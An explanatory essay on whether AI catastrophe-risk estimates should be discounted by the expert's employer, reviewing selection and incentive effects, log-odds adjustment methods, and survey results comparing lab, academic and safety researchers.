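# Whether to discount AI risk estimates according to the expert's institutional affiliation

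## What does it mean to discount a risk estimate for the expert's employer?

Researchers, executives and forecasters now publish AI risk estimates, popularly called P(doom). A risk estimate is a stated probability that AI will cause a specified disaster, such as human extinction or the death of a tenth of humanity, by a given date. Many of the people who publish these estimates receive a salary or grant from an organisation with some stake in the answer, and readers disagree about whether that should change how they treat the number.

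Suppose three people estimate the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity this century. The first, who says 4%, works at a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable general AI models. The second, who says 10%, works at a university. The third, who says 25%, works at a safety organisation, a non-profit or institute whose main work is reducing risks from advanced AI. The average is 13%, but readers who adjust for affiliation (the organisation that employs or funds each expert) can reach different answers. One reader raises the 4% because the lab employee's pay depends on AI development continuing. Another lowers the 25% because the safety researcher would have little to do if the danger were small. A third gives more weight to the 4% because the lab employee has seen systems that the other two experts have not.

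The ordering in this example is invented, and real people do not follow it so neatly. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Both men work on safety inside a frontier lab, so a reader who expects lab staff to play the danger down and safety researchers to play it up would have conflicting expectations about each of them.

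### Why the employer matters more than in other forecasting

In most forecasting, nobody needs to ask who pays the forecaster, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. If a meteorologist employed by an umbrella maker exaggerated the chance of rain, people would find out within a season. The psychologist Philip Tetlock built his studies of expert prediction on this kind of check, which Harford reduces to tying the forecast to an objective measure, then waiting until a set deadline. Waiting doesn't work for a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to score it if it came true. For lesser catastrophes, the wait is too long to help anyone who must decide now.

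A reader could instead rely on the forecaster's record on other questions. Superforecasters, made famous by Tetlock's work, are generalists with a measured record of high accuracy on short-range questions. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that such a record carries over to an event so unlike any that people have forecast before. They also show how hard it is to detect errors about rare events. Suppose forecaster F always states the true probability of an event, while forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is better, but if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic scoring rule. Under the Brier score, which penalises the squared error,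 it would take about a trillion. A forecaster who habitually rates one-in-a-million risks as one in a hundred can therefore have an excellent record. The logarithmic rule does penalise the opposite mistake severely, but only once a rare event has happened.

Harford describes a partial solution, a new project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters predict smaller AI disasters as well as large ones, down to those that kill a thousand people. Small disasters can happen soon enough for the forecasts to be scored, and they may provide some information about the large ones. For now, though, readers have no direct score for deciding whom to trust, so they rely on what they can see, including the expert's employer.

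The second reason is that the companies hold much of the relevant evidence. In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, reproduced the letter in testimony to the US Senate (Saunders 2024). The signatories wrote that AI companies have substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how good their safeguards are and how large the various risks may be, but only weak obligations to share any of it. They also wrote that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. So a reader who wants estimates from the best-informed group has to get them from a group with a great deal of money at stake.

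### Excluding, down-weighting, shifting

Discounting an estimate means adjusting it in any way because of the expert's affiliation. It takes three forms, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The bluntest way to discount an estimate is to exclude it. Excluding the lab employee's estimate leaves 10% and 25%, which raises the average to 17.5%. Excluding the safety researcher's instead leaves 4% and 10%, for an average of 7%. A reader who excludes both is left with only the professor's 10%, and relying on that makes sense only if universities don't also influence their employees' estimates.

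Down-weighting keeps all three estimates but gives one of them less weight, for example by counting the lab employee's half as much as each of the others. The combined figure then moves towards the other two. A reader who does this claims only that the 4% is less informative than the other estimates, not that it is too low. She may do it because she cannot tell whether the employer's influence raises or lowers the estimate.

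Shifting means adjusting the estimate and then giving it full weight. A reader who believes that lab staff understate the danger might treat the 4% as 8%, and one who believes that safety staff overstate it might treat the 25% as 14%. This method requires the most knowledge from the reader, who must know both the direction and the size of the distortion. It also wastes the least information, because a known error can be corrected, as with a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy.

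Shifting estimates by a fixed number of percentage points works badly, because taking five points off 4% gives a negative probability. Forecasters therefore often work in log-odds. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1−p), where p is the probability that it happens. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or −2.20 in log-odds; 25% is odds of 1 to 3, or −1.10; and 50% is even odds, or zero. Doubling the odds always adds 0.69 to the log-odds, which raises the lab employee's 4% to 7.7%, and halving them subtracts 0.69, which lowers the safety researcher's 25% to 14.3%.

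One can also average people's estimates on this scale. *Aggregating forecasts* gives the example of two forecasts of rain, 80% and 99% (odds of 4 to 1 and 99 to 1), which pool to 95.2%, compared with a plain average of 89.5%. Another post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, favors the plain average. The choice matters for estimates as far apart as 4% and 25%.

### What could make one group's numbers differ from another's

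Suppose the safety organisation's staff do give higher estimates than the lab's. This could be a selection effect, in which people with certain views are more likely to join, be hired, stay or answer a survey. A participant in the discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* draws a comparison with the philosophy of religion, where most specialists are theists, though it would be a mistake to conclude from this that most philosophers are. Employers select too, and *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* lists selective hiring among the ways a firm can end up with staff whose beliefs suit its finances. Departures also change the average estimate. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, the average level of worry among the remaining staff presumably fell a little, though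 none of them had changed their mind.

An incentive effect is a change in what a person believes or says, caused by what she stands to gain or lose. An engineer whose shares in a lab have tripled may sincerely come to find the reassuring arguments more persuasive. Incentives can also lead a person to keep quiet about what she believes. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that build better AI systems. One doctoral student told them that raising such scenarios in academic circles risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". That incentive pushes estimates from university researchers down. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that incentives push estimates up in the AI safety community, where they think a high number has become a way to show commitment.

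Neither effect is the same as a conflict of interest, a term people often use as an accusation. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which is about medicine, defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional judgment. A professor whose laboratory is funded by an AI company therefore has a conflict even if she would give exactly the same estimate without the funding, and saying so is not a criticism of her character. *Principles* also counts professional advancement and recognition as secondary interests. It explains that policies concentrate on money because money is easier to measure and to regulate fairly, not because it corrupts more. By this definition, an advocacy group can have a conflict of interest just as a company can, if the group's influence grows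 with public alarm.

A statement against interest is a claim that would harm the speaker's own interests if people believed it, as when an employee who holds shares in a lab says that governments should halt the lab's main product. Listeners tend to find such claims more credible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, kept his freedom to make them by declining to sign a non-disparagement agreement. This put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the industry. His willingness to take that risk is good evidence that he was sincere, but rather weaker evidence that he was right.

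The last term is shared group error, an error common to the members of a group, so polling more of them does not average it out. If everyone at an organisation learned about AI risk from the same few arguments, and one of those arguments is wrong, polling fifty of them instead of five makes the average steadier but not more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection to both surveys of AI researchers and forecasting tournaments.

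### Two opposed worries

People who favour discounting fear that those with a stake in the risk estimate will set it. The most common worry is that the labs exaggerate the risk. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports that critics have often dismissed executives' warnings as marketing for powerful products or as a bid for regulation that would favour the market leaders. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, also makes the marketing charge, and Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. The signatories of the 2024 letter feared instead that companies would keep quiet about risks to escape oversight. Safety groups face similar suspicion. Zvi, in *AI #189*, a newsletter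 sympathetic to them, complains of ad hominem attacks on anyone associated with AI safety. Outsiders have few ways to settle these disputes. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* observes that people who can't see inside the labs can only wonder whether the alarm is sincere.

The opposite worry is that discounting ignores the people who know most. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that they had watched capabilities grow at first hand and had seen successive arguments for an imminent slowdown turn out false. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as concerned, and that the executives now issuing warnings issued the same ones before they had companies to promote. This is a good reply to the charge of a plot but a weaker reason to resist discounting, because if outsiders give similar estimates,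 leaving out the insiders changes little. The case for including insiders rests on what only they have seen, which is not the basis for everything they say. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes this distinction sensibly about Coxon, who spent about three years at the two companies and can testify to what people there commonly think, while other things he says are speculative or outside his expertise.

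*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two sceptics of AI risk estimates, notes that the most extreme concern often comes from the people building the technology, and that commentators take this as proof either of danger or of an ulterior motive. Unless readers have some independent idea of whether an employer biases estimates up or down, they can interpret an expert's affiliation to support whatever they already thought.

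### Who has to decide

Three kinds of decision-maker face this question, and they have different options. A forecast aggregator, such as a forecasting platform or a research group that runs surveys, combines many estimates into one and has to choose how much weight to give each, even if it weights them all equally. It can reduce an estimate's weight without excluding it, and it can publish the result with and without the discount, so its mistakes are fairly easy to undo.

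A hearing has few seats, so a policymaker choosing whom to consult can rarely give an expert partial weight, and in practice mostly has to include or exclude them. Field and colleagues found a wide gap between labs and universities and conclude that policy discussions should include both. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in the preface to their 2026 reposting, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, where they ask policymakers to recognise that none of these probabilities comes from a validated method. If they are right, adjusting the figures for affiliation cannot make them reliable enough to inform policy.

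Funders of AI safety research often take advice from the people who stand to receive their money. If a foundation asks safety researchers how large the risk is in order to decide how much to give, those researchers have a financial interest in a high estimate. If it asks only people with nothing to gain, it may end up with people who have never studied the risk. Its grants also determine who can afford to work on the question, and so whose estimates it will be reading in five years.

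## Do AI risk estimates differ by affiliation?

Of the three invented experts, the lab employee gave 4%, the professor 10% and the safety researcher 25%. Real estimates follow about half of this pattern. People who work on AI safety do give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. But there is little sign that researchers at companies give lower estimates than researchers at universities, and hardly any evidence about the staff of frontier labs alone.

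Surveys of AI risk rarely group respondents by employer. They group them by discipline, by type of work, or simply as experts and non-experts, so a safety researcher at Google DeepMind could fall into a different group in each survey.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that collects and studies forecasts, surveys the same group of experts every month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the panel's ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them for the chance, by 2030, 2050 and 2100, of an AI-related disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered separately for slow progress, where AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates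 for 2100 of 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The medians were 1% and 5% for 2050, and 0.08% and 1% for 2030.

The 2% and the 10% each assume that one scenario has come about, so neither is an overall estimate. A rough overall estimate requires a probability for each scenario. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked a separate set of economists about three very similar scenarios. On average, the economists gave rapid progress 14%, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between about 3% and 7%. This calculation is crude because it combines one group's scenario probabilities with another group's risk estimates, but its result is still fairer to compare with unconditional estimates than the 10% is.

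LEAP's panellists had earlier given rapid progress a higher probability, 23%. However, that question asked them to predict how the panel would describe the world in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out an error involving this framing.

The institute's summary of the ninth wave gives one median for all the experts, so a reader cannot tell whether panellists from AI companies differed from professors or policy researchers. It does give separate medians for superforecasters and the public. For a much milder event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Most superforecasters have no career in AI at stake, yet they were slightly more pessimistic than the experts on this question.

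The panel's latest comparison between kinds of expert comes from its first three waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) drew on 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The differences between the four groups' forecasts were small and rarely significant, even though economists have a reputation for doubting that AI will change much, and company staff for expecting it to change everything. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20, and the extra dozen means little because the same people and similar questions recur throughout the comparisons.

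This is good evidence about forecasts of AI progress but much weaker evidence about risk estimates, because the questions concerned capabilities and adoption. Panellists predicted, for example, what share of American working hours AI would assist in 2030 (the median expert said 18%), what share of the country's electricity it would use (7%), and what share of adults would use it daily for companionship (15%). People who agree on all three could still disagree about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

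A finding of no difference between the four groups is also compatible with large differences between particular employers within them. Only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy group included staff of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, AI Now, which concentrates on the power of technology companies, and the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation. If some of these people expect disaster and others think the fear is overblown, their combined forecast could easily be close to the computer scientists'.

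Lab staff were also less likely to take part. They made up 18% of the people the institute invited but only 8% of those who responded. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members have long worried about AI, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. (This group was broadly defined to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.) Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to bring both groups closer to their shares of the invitees and saw no meaningful change in the overall results. This is reassuring about Effective Altruists, because many of them responded. The check is weaker for lab staff, because it gives about twice as much influence to each employee who responded and assumes that those who didn't respond hold similar views.

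The median panellist expected much slower progress than the leaders of the AI labs, who had predicted that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029. Industry panellists made similar forecasts to the rest of the panel, so a chief executive's public statements seem to be a poor guide to what people across the industry believe. They may be a better guide to opinion inside the executive's own company, but the panel had too few people from any one lab to test this.

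### Economists, companies and think tanks

Karger and colleagues ran their own survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 from think tanks and other policy organisations. They too found that differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group.

You can infer rather little about a forecaster's growth estimate from the fact that she works in AI. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expects 5.3%. The gap is substantial, but AI experts were very unsure of their own forecasts. Their typical range was 2.3% to 9.3%, which mostly overlaps with the economists' typical range of 1% to 7%. When the forecasts didn't assume rapid progress, the two medians were only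 half a percentage point apart.

The "AI experts" in these results are the company staff and the policy researchers combined. Combining groups of 27 and 25 people was sensible, but it prevents a comparison between people who build AI for companies and people who study it at think tanks. Growth forecasts are also a poor measure of beliefs about catastrophe, since an economist who expects 3.5% growth and an engineer who expects 5.3% may both dismiss the risk of extinction.

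### Safety leaders and AI researchers

The answer changes when people in AI safety are counted as a separate group. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers shared, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%. Nobody gave less than 5%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

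The 25% covers more than the chance that AI kills everyone. The organisers' question didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking largely of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The question also counted disempowerment, which respondents understood in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that disempowerment need not make the future bad.

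In 2023, AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, used similar wording to ask people who had published at leading AI venues how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents. The question had no deadline, which should, if anything, have raised the estimates.

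Comparing medians, the safety leaders' odds of disaster are more than six times the researchers' (1 to 3, compared with 1 to 19). Comparing means instead, they are a little under three times as high, because a minority of AI researchers give very high probabilities, which raises their group's mean. A reader who wants to correct for the difference would therefore make a much larger correction using the medians than using the means. Some of the gap may also be unrelated to affiliation, since AI improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026 and the researchers might give higher answers today.

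The AI Impacts sample included authors from both companies and universities, so its headline figures don't help compare the two groups. The survey of AI experts that the Pew Research Center published in 2025 doesn't help either. Murphy and colleagues point out that Pew asked for opinions about AI's impact over the next twenty years, not forecasts of measurable outcomes. Splitting the answers by employer would therefore show attitudes to AI but not risk estimates.

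Some estimates are far higher than 5% or 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mainly covers the audience at a Harvard University event, who answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event started. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, well above the estimates of people who lead safety organisations. The audience members had no common employer, only enough interest in the subject to attend a talk about it, so people can give high estimates without being paid by a safety organisation.

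### Safety researchers, academics and industry side by side

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, compared all three groups in one survey. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and about a tenth replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The group averages for five of the statements were:

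| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

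Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, and their averages were less than half a point apart on all nine statements. Industry staff were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but they were the least inclined of the three groups to call safety work a waste of time. Safety researchers answered very differently from both groups on most of the statements about danger.

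The groups were small. Field reports 111 respondents in all, but only seven safety researchers seem to have rated the statements, judging by their averages, which are all whole numbers of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example). The percentages for each occupation fit 57 academics and 14 people from industry. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain their answers. On whether the risks are overstated, the average ratings of safety researchers and academics differed by 1.7 points, which is three to four times the standard error implied by the spread of answers across the whole survey. The 0.3-point gap between academics and industry is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be noise.

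Agreement on a five-point scale isn't a probability either. A respondent who gives extinction a 2% chance may still strongly agree that researchers should be concerned about it. Field also asked people what they were working on, not who employed them. A safety researcher at Anthropic would presumably have ticked "AI safety researcher", so the industry column may leave out the lab employees who worry most.

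Taken with the summit and AI Impacts figures, this makes the difference between safety specialists and other AI researchers fairly well established. The difference is large in both probabilities and attitudes, but its exact size is uncertain because every sample of safety specialists here is small and self-selected. The similarity between academics and company researchers is more tentative. LEAP supports it with a decent sample, but on questions about progress. Field supports it on questions about danger, but with only 14 people from industry.

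### Earlier surveys and a forecasting tournament

Writers on AI risk still quote several studies from 2021 to 2023. These are out of date, since their participants had not seen anything like today's systems, but two of the studies shaped how people think about group differences.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters and experts in subjects relevant to existential risk from June to October 2022. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Excluding the few people who answered zero, the middle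 90% of the extinction estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The tournament found a large gap between specialists' and generalists' estimates. People sometimes cite this as evidence that insiders exaggerate, but specialists work for all sorts of employers. A university professor and a lab researcher would both have counted as experts.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up project in which concerned experts and sceptics spent eight weeks trying to understand their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the two groups, each with 11 members. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned experts came through referrals from the wider Effective Altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The organisers picked people who already disagreed strongly.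 That was useful for studying why people disagree, but it means the gap between the two groups does not measure how far safety organisations differ from anyone else.

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, surveyed people who worked on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind and several non-profits and university centres. The median estimate among the 44 who replied was a 30% chance that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. That outcome is much broader than extinction. Some respondents worked at frontier labs, but they had chosen to study the danger, so their answers are weak evidence of what their colleagues thought.

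Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts in 2023 about practices that labs might adopt, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. Lab staff agreed more with the proposals overall than people from universities or civil society did, which is some evidence against the view that lab staff are complacent. But support for a safety test doesn't imply a particular risk estimate, since a person can favour the test because she thinks the danger is great or because the test is cheap.

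### How much the question matters

The estimates with a stated probability are easiest to compare side by side:

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026, assuming rapid progress | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people in five years | 2100 | 10% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026, assuming slow progress | Same | 2100 | 2% |
| 59 safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
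| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | No deadline | 5% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people in five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people in five years | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

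In the table, only the tournament groups answered the same question at the same time. In the tournament, the same experts gave estimates of 12% for mass death and 3% for extinction. This fourfold difference from changing the outcome is about as large as many of the differences between groups.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a much lower threshold for catastrophe and reported far higher estimates. It consulted 272 experts between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. On average, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments add no new safeguards. The median LEAP expert gave only a 1% chance by 2030, even with rapid progress.

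The twentyfold gap between the two panels' estimates may overstate how much they differ in worry. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. LEAP required the death of a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people. The 21.5% is also a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, while the 1% is a median. And the Delphi experts rated only the risks they knew about, which Saeri and colleagues suspect are the ones that worry them most. Anyone who attributed the difference between a Delphi panellist from a think tank and a LEAP panellist from a lab to their employers would be badly wrong.

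The Delphi panel included people from universities, companies, governments and civil society, so the study could in principle have compared those groups, but its main text reports them all together. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, and argue that anonymous answers and aggregate reporting limit the influence of those interests. Anonymity removes the temptation to please an employer, but it can't do much about views that people sincerely hold because of where they work, and readers can't look for that influence in a single combined figure.

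### Frontier-lab staff on their own

None of these surveys is a good measure of how staff at frontier labs estimate AI risk. Field's 14 industry respondents could have worked at any company that uses machine learning. Bensinger reached lab researchers who studied long-term risk, and the tournament grouped its experts by subject. LEAP has the most promising sample, but the institute's summary of the ninth wave doesn't give the lab employees' answers separately.

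If the survey did report lab staff's estimates separately, they would be hard to interpret. Even if all 20 panellists from the five leading companies had answered, a 95% confidence interval for their median would run from the sixth-lowest answer to the sixth-highest, which covers nearly the whole middle half of the sample. The middle half of the safety leaders' estimates ran from 14% to 50%. If lab staff disagreed as much, the survey could not distinguish a typical estimate of 20% from one of 40%. The median would be more precise if lab staff mostly agreed, but nobody has shown that they do.

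Other evidence about the labs is suggestive at best. In 25 interviews about AI systems that build better AI systems, Field, Douglas and Krueger found a wide gap between lab and university researchers. This is compatible with the similarity found elsewhere between industry and academia, because lab staff have unusual experience with the subject of the interviews and most people in the AI industry do not work at a frontier lab. But 25 interviews can't establish how common a view is, and opinions about automated research are not estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

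Some lab employees have published individual estimates, including Evan Hubinger and Neel Nanda, but both work on safety and chose to share their views. An engineer who makes models run faster and thinks the risk is one in a thousand has less reason to publish her estimate. To find out what lab employees in general think, someone would have to draw a random sample from across the labs, ask everyone the same question with the same deadline, and get most of them to reply. LEAP's experience suggests that getting enough replies would be difficult.

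## Do the differences come from who joins or from what joining does?

Even if someone drew that random sample and found that lab staff give much lower estimates than safety researchers, they would not know why. The labs might attract people who already think the risk is small, or working there might make people with ordinary views less worried. Anyone who wants to discount the estimates needs to know which, because the two causes require different corrections.

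### Gaps that open without anyone changing their mind

A computer science graduate who thinks AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone has a strong reason to work on preventing it, while one who puts the chance at one in ten thousand has almost none. The second graduate will probably work on something else, such as chips or search engines, and never publish a risk estimate. Safety organisations would therefore have worried staff even if working there changed nobody's mind. The effect of self-selection is harder to predict at the labs, because some worried people may refuse to work for them while others join in the hope of making the systems safer.

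Employers then choose among the people who apply. Applicants who think the danger is large will tend to give better answers when an interviewer at a safety organisation asks why they want the job. A manager at a lab may pass over a candidate who seems likely to object to the next product. Such choices can shift the average risk estimate among an institution's staff even if no one asks applicants for their estimates.

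Departures can widen the gap between two organisations' average risk estimates by lowering one and raising the other. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, of whom 90 put the risk at 5% and ten put it at 50%, for an average of 9.5%. The ten resign and join a safety organisation whose 40 staff had an average estimate of 25%. The lab's average falls to 5% and the safety organisation's rises to 30%. The gap grows from 15.5 percentage points to 25, although none of the 140 people has changed their estimate.

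Surveys add another selection effect, because only people who reply appear in the results. LEAP reweighted its lab staff's replies to correct the balance between employers, but this doesn't correct the balance between worried and unworried staff at the same employer. If a lab discouraged its staff from answering, non-response would also partly reflect incentives, because the employees with the most to lose would be the least likely to reply.

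### What a job can do to an estimate

Pay can sway what people sincerely believe, and so can loyalty. A lab employee who gives a high estimate of risk implies that her friends at work are doing something reckless, and a safety researcher who gives a low one implies that his friends have wasted years.

Colleagues also influence each other by treating each other's views as evidence. If a new employee hears forty sensible people put the risk at 20%, she has some reason to move towards 20%. But the forty may have learned their views from one another, in which case she is counting one opinion many times. This is not an incentive effect, because she gains nothing by agreeing, but it does lead the group to share the same errors.

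Colleagues can also come to different estimates of AI risk because their employer shows some information only to the staff who need it. One engineer may see a new model's test scores and little else, while a colleague whose job is to make the model misbehave sees mostly its failures. Both can reason well from what they have seen and arrive at very different estimates.

A job can also teach people something true about the risk. A change of mind after joining is therefore not automatically a distortion.

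### A worked example

Suppose experts' honest estimates follow a normal distribution in log-odds. The median is 10%, which is −2.20 in log-odds, and the standard deviation is 1.5, so about two-thirds of the experts give estimates between 2.4% and 33%. Suppose also that everyone below the median joins a lab and everyone above it joins a safety organisation.

The median lab employee is now at the 25th percentile of the whole profession. On a normal curve, that is 0.674 standard deviations below the profession's median, or 1.01 in log-odds, which puts the employee's estimate at −3.21 in log-odds, or about 4%. The median safety researcher is the same distance above the profession's median, at −1.19, or about 23%. The safety researcher's odds are seven and a half times the lab employee's, although nobody is biased or has changed their mind.

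This gap is slightly larger than the one between the median safety leader and the median AI researcher in the surveys, so selection could in principle account for all of that difference. The sorting in the example is extreme, but even if one person in five goes to the "wrong" employer, the medians are still 5% and 19%.

Each person in the example would have given the same estimate in any other job, so once a reader knows that an expert said 4%, learning that she works at a lab adds no information. Selection does change what the group's average represents. The lab's 4% is the median of the less worried half of the profession, and a reader is mistaken only if he takes it for the view of the whole profession.

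The remedy is to reweight the sample. Suppose a survey reaches 90 lab employees and ten safety researchers, and averaging their estimates in log-odds gives about 4%. Counting each safety researcher nine times as heavily as each lab employee raises the average to 10%, the right figure for the whole profession. A reader who suspected the lab of bias might instead shift its employees' estimates upwards until their average matched the safety researchers'. That would give 27%, which is too high because working at the lab hadn't biased the employees' estimates.

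Now suppose that employers hire by lottery, without any selection. The median honest estimate in both groups is 23%, but working at a lab lowers the log-odds of each employee's estimate by 2.02. The reported medians are again 4% at the labs and 23% at the safety organisations. A reader who rebalances the groups gets 10%, which is much too low because half of the estimates in the average are wrong. He should raise the log-odds of the lab estimates by 2.02 or, if he doesn't know the size of the effect, give those estimates less weight. It is equally possible that the honest median is 4% in both groups and that working at a safety organisation raises people's estimates.

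| What produced medians of 4% and 23% | Correction | Median honest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by opinion | Give each half of the profession equal weight | 10% |
| Lab work lowers estimates | Shift the lab's estimates up | 23% |
| Safety work raises estimates | Shift the safety organisation's estimates down | 4% |

The medians can't distinguish these cases, but the full set of answers might. If people sorted perfectly by their estimates, no lab employee would give more than 10%. If lab work lowered everyone's estimate instead, the answers would stay widely spread, and about one lab employee in eleven would still give more than 23%. Real sorting is looser, so the two patterns would be harder to tell apart. The safety leaders at the February 2026 summit provide only weak evidence of selection. None of them answered below 5%, which looks like the sharp cutoff that selection would leave,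 but a bell curve fitted to their answers would put only two to five people below 5% anyway.

Non-response affects survey results the same way selection into a job does. If experts whose estimates are above 10% are twice as likely to answer a survey as those whose estimates are below it, the median reply is about 15%.

Rebalancing also requires the reader to know who belongs in the full population. In the example, everyone joins one of two employers. In reality, many of the people who think the risk is negligible have gone to work on something else, and no list of them exists. A survey that weighted labs, universities and safety organisations perfectly would still leave them out.

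### Philosophers of religion

In philosophy, specialists in religion are much more likely than their colleagues to be theists. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, compares three earlier surveys. In one survey of 931 philosophers, 72% of the 47 who specialised in religion were theists, compared with 12% of the rest. The other two found 73% compared with 24%, and 60.5% compared with 15%.

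These figures could be taken as evidence for God, since the people who know the arguments best are the most convinced, or believers may be more likely to choose the subject. De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion, including graduate students, how they came to the field and whether their beliefs had changed. Of these, 85 were theists, 25 were atheists and eight were agnostics. In the same group, 44% gave their religious upbringing or identity as a reason for specialising, and 30% worked at faith-based institutions, some of which may prefer to hire believers.

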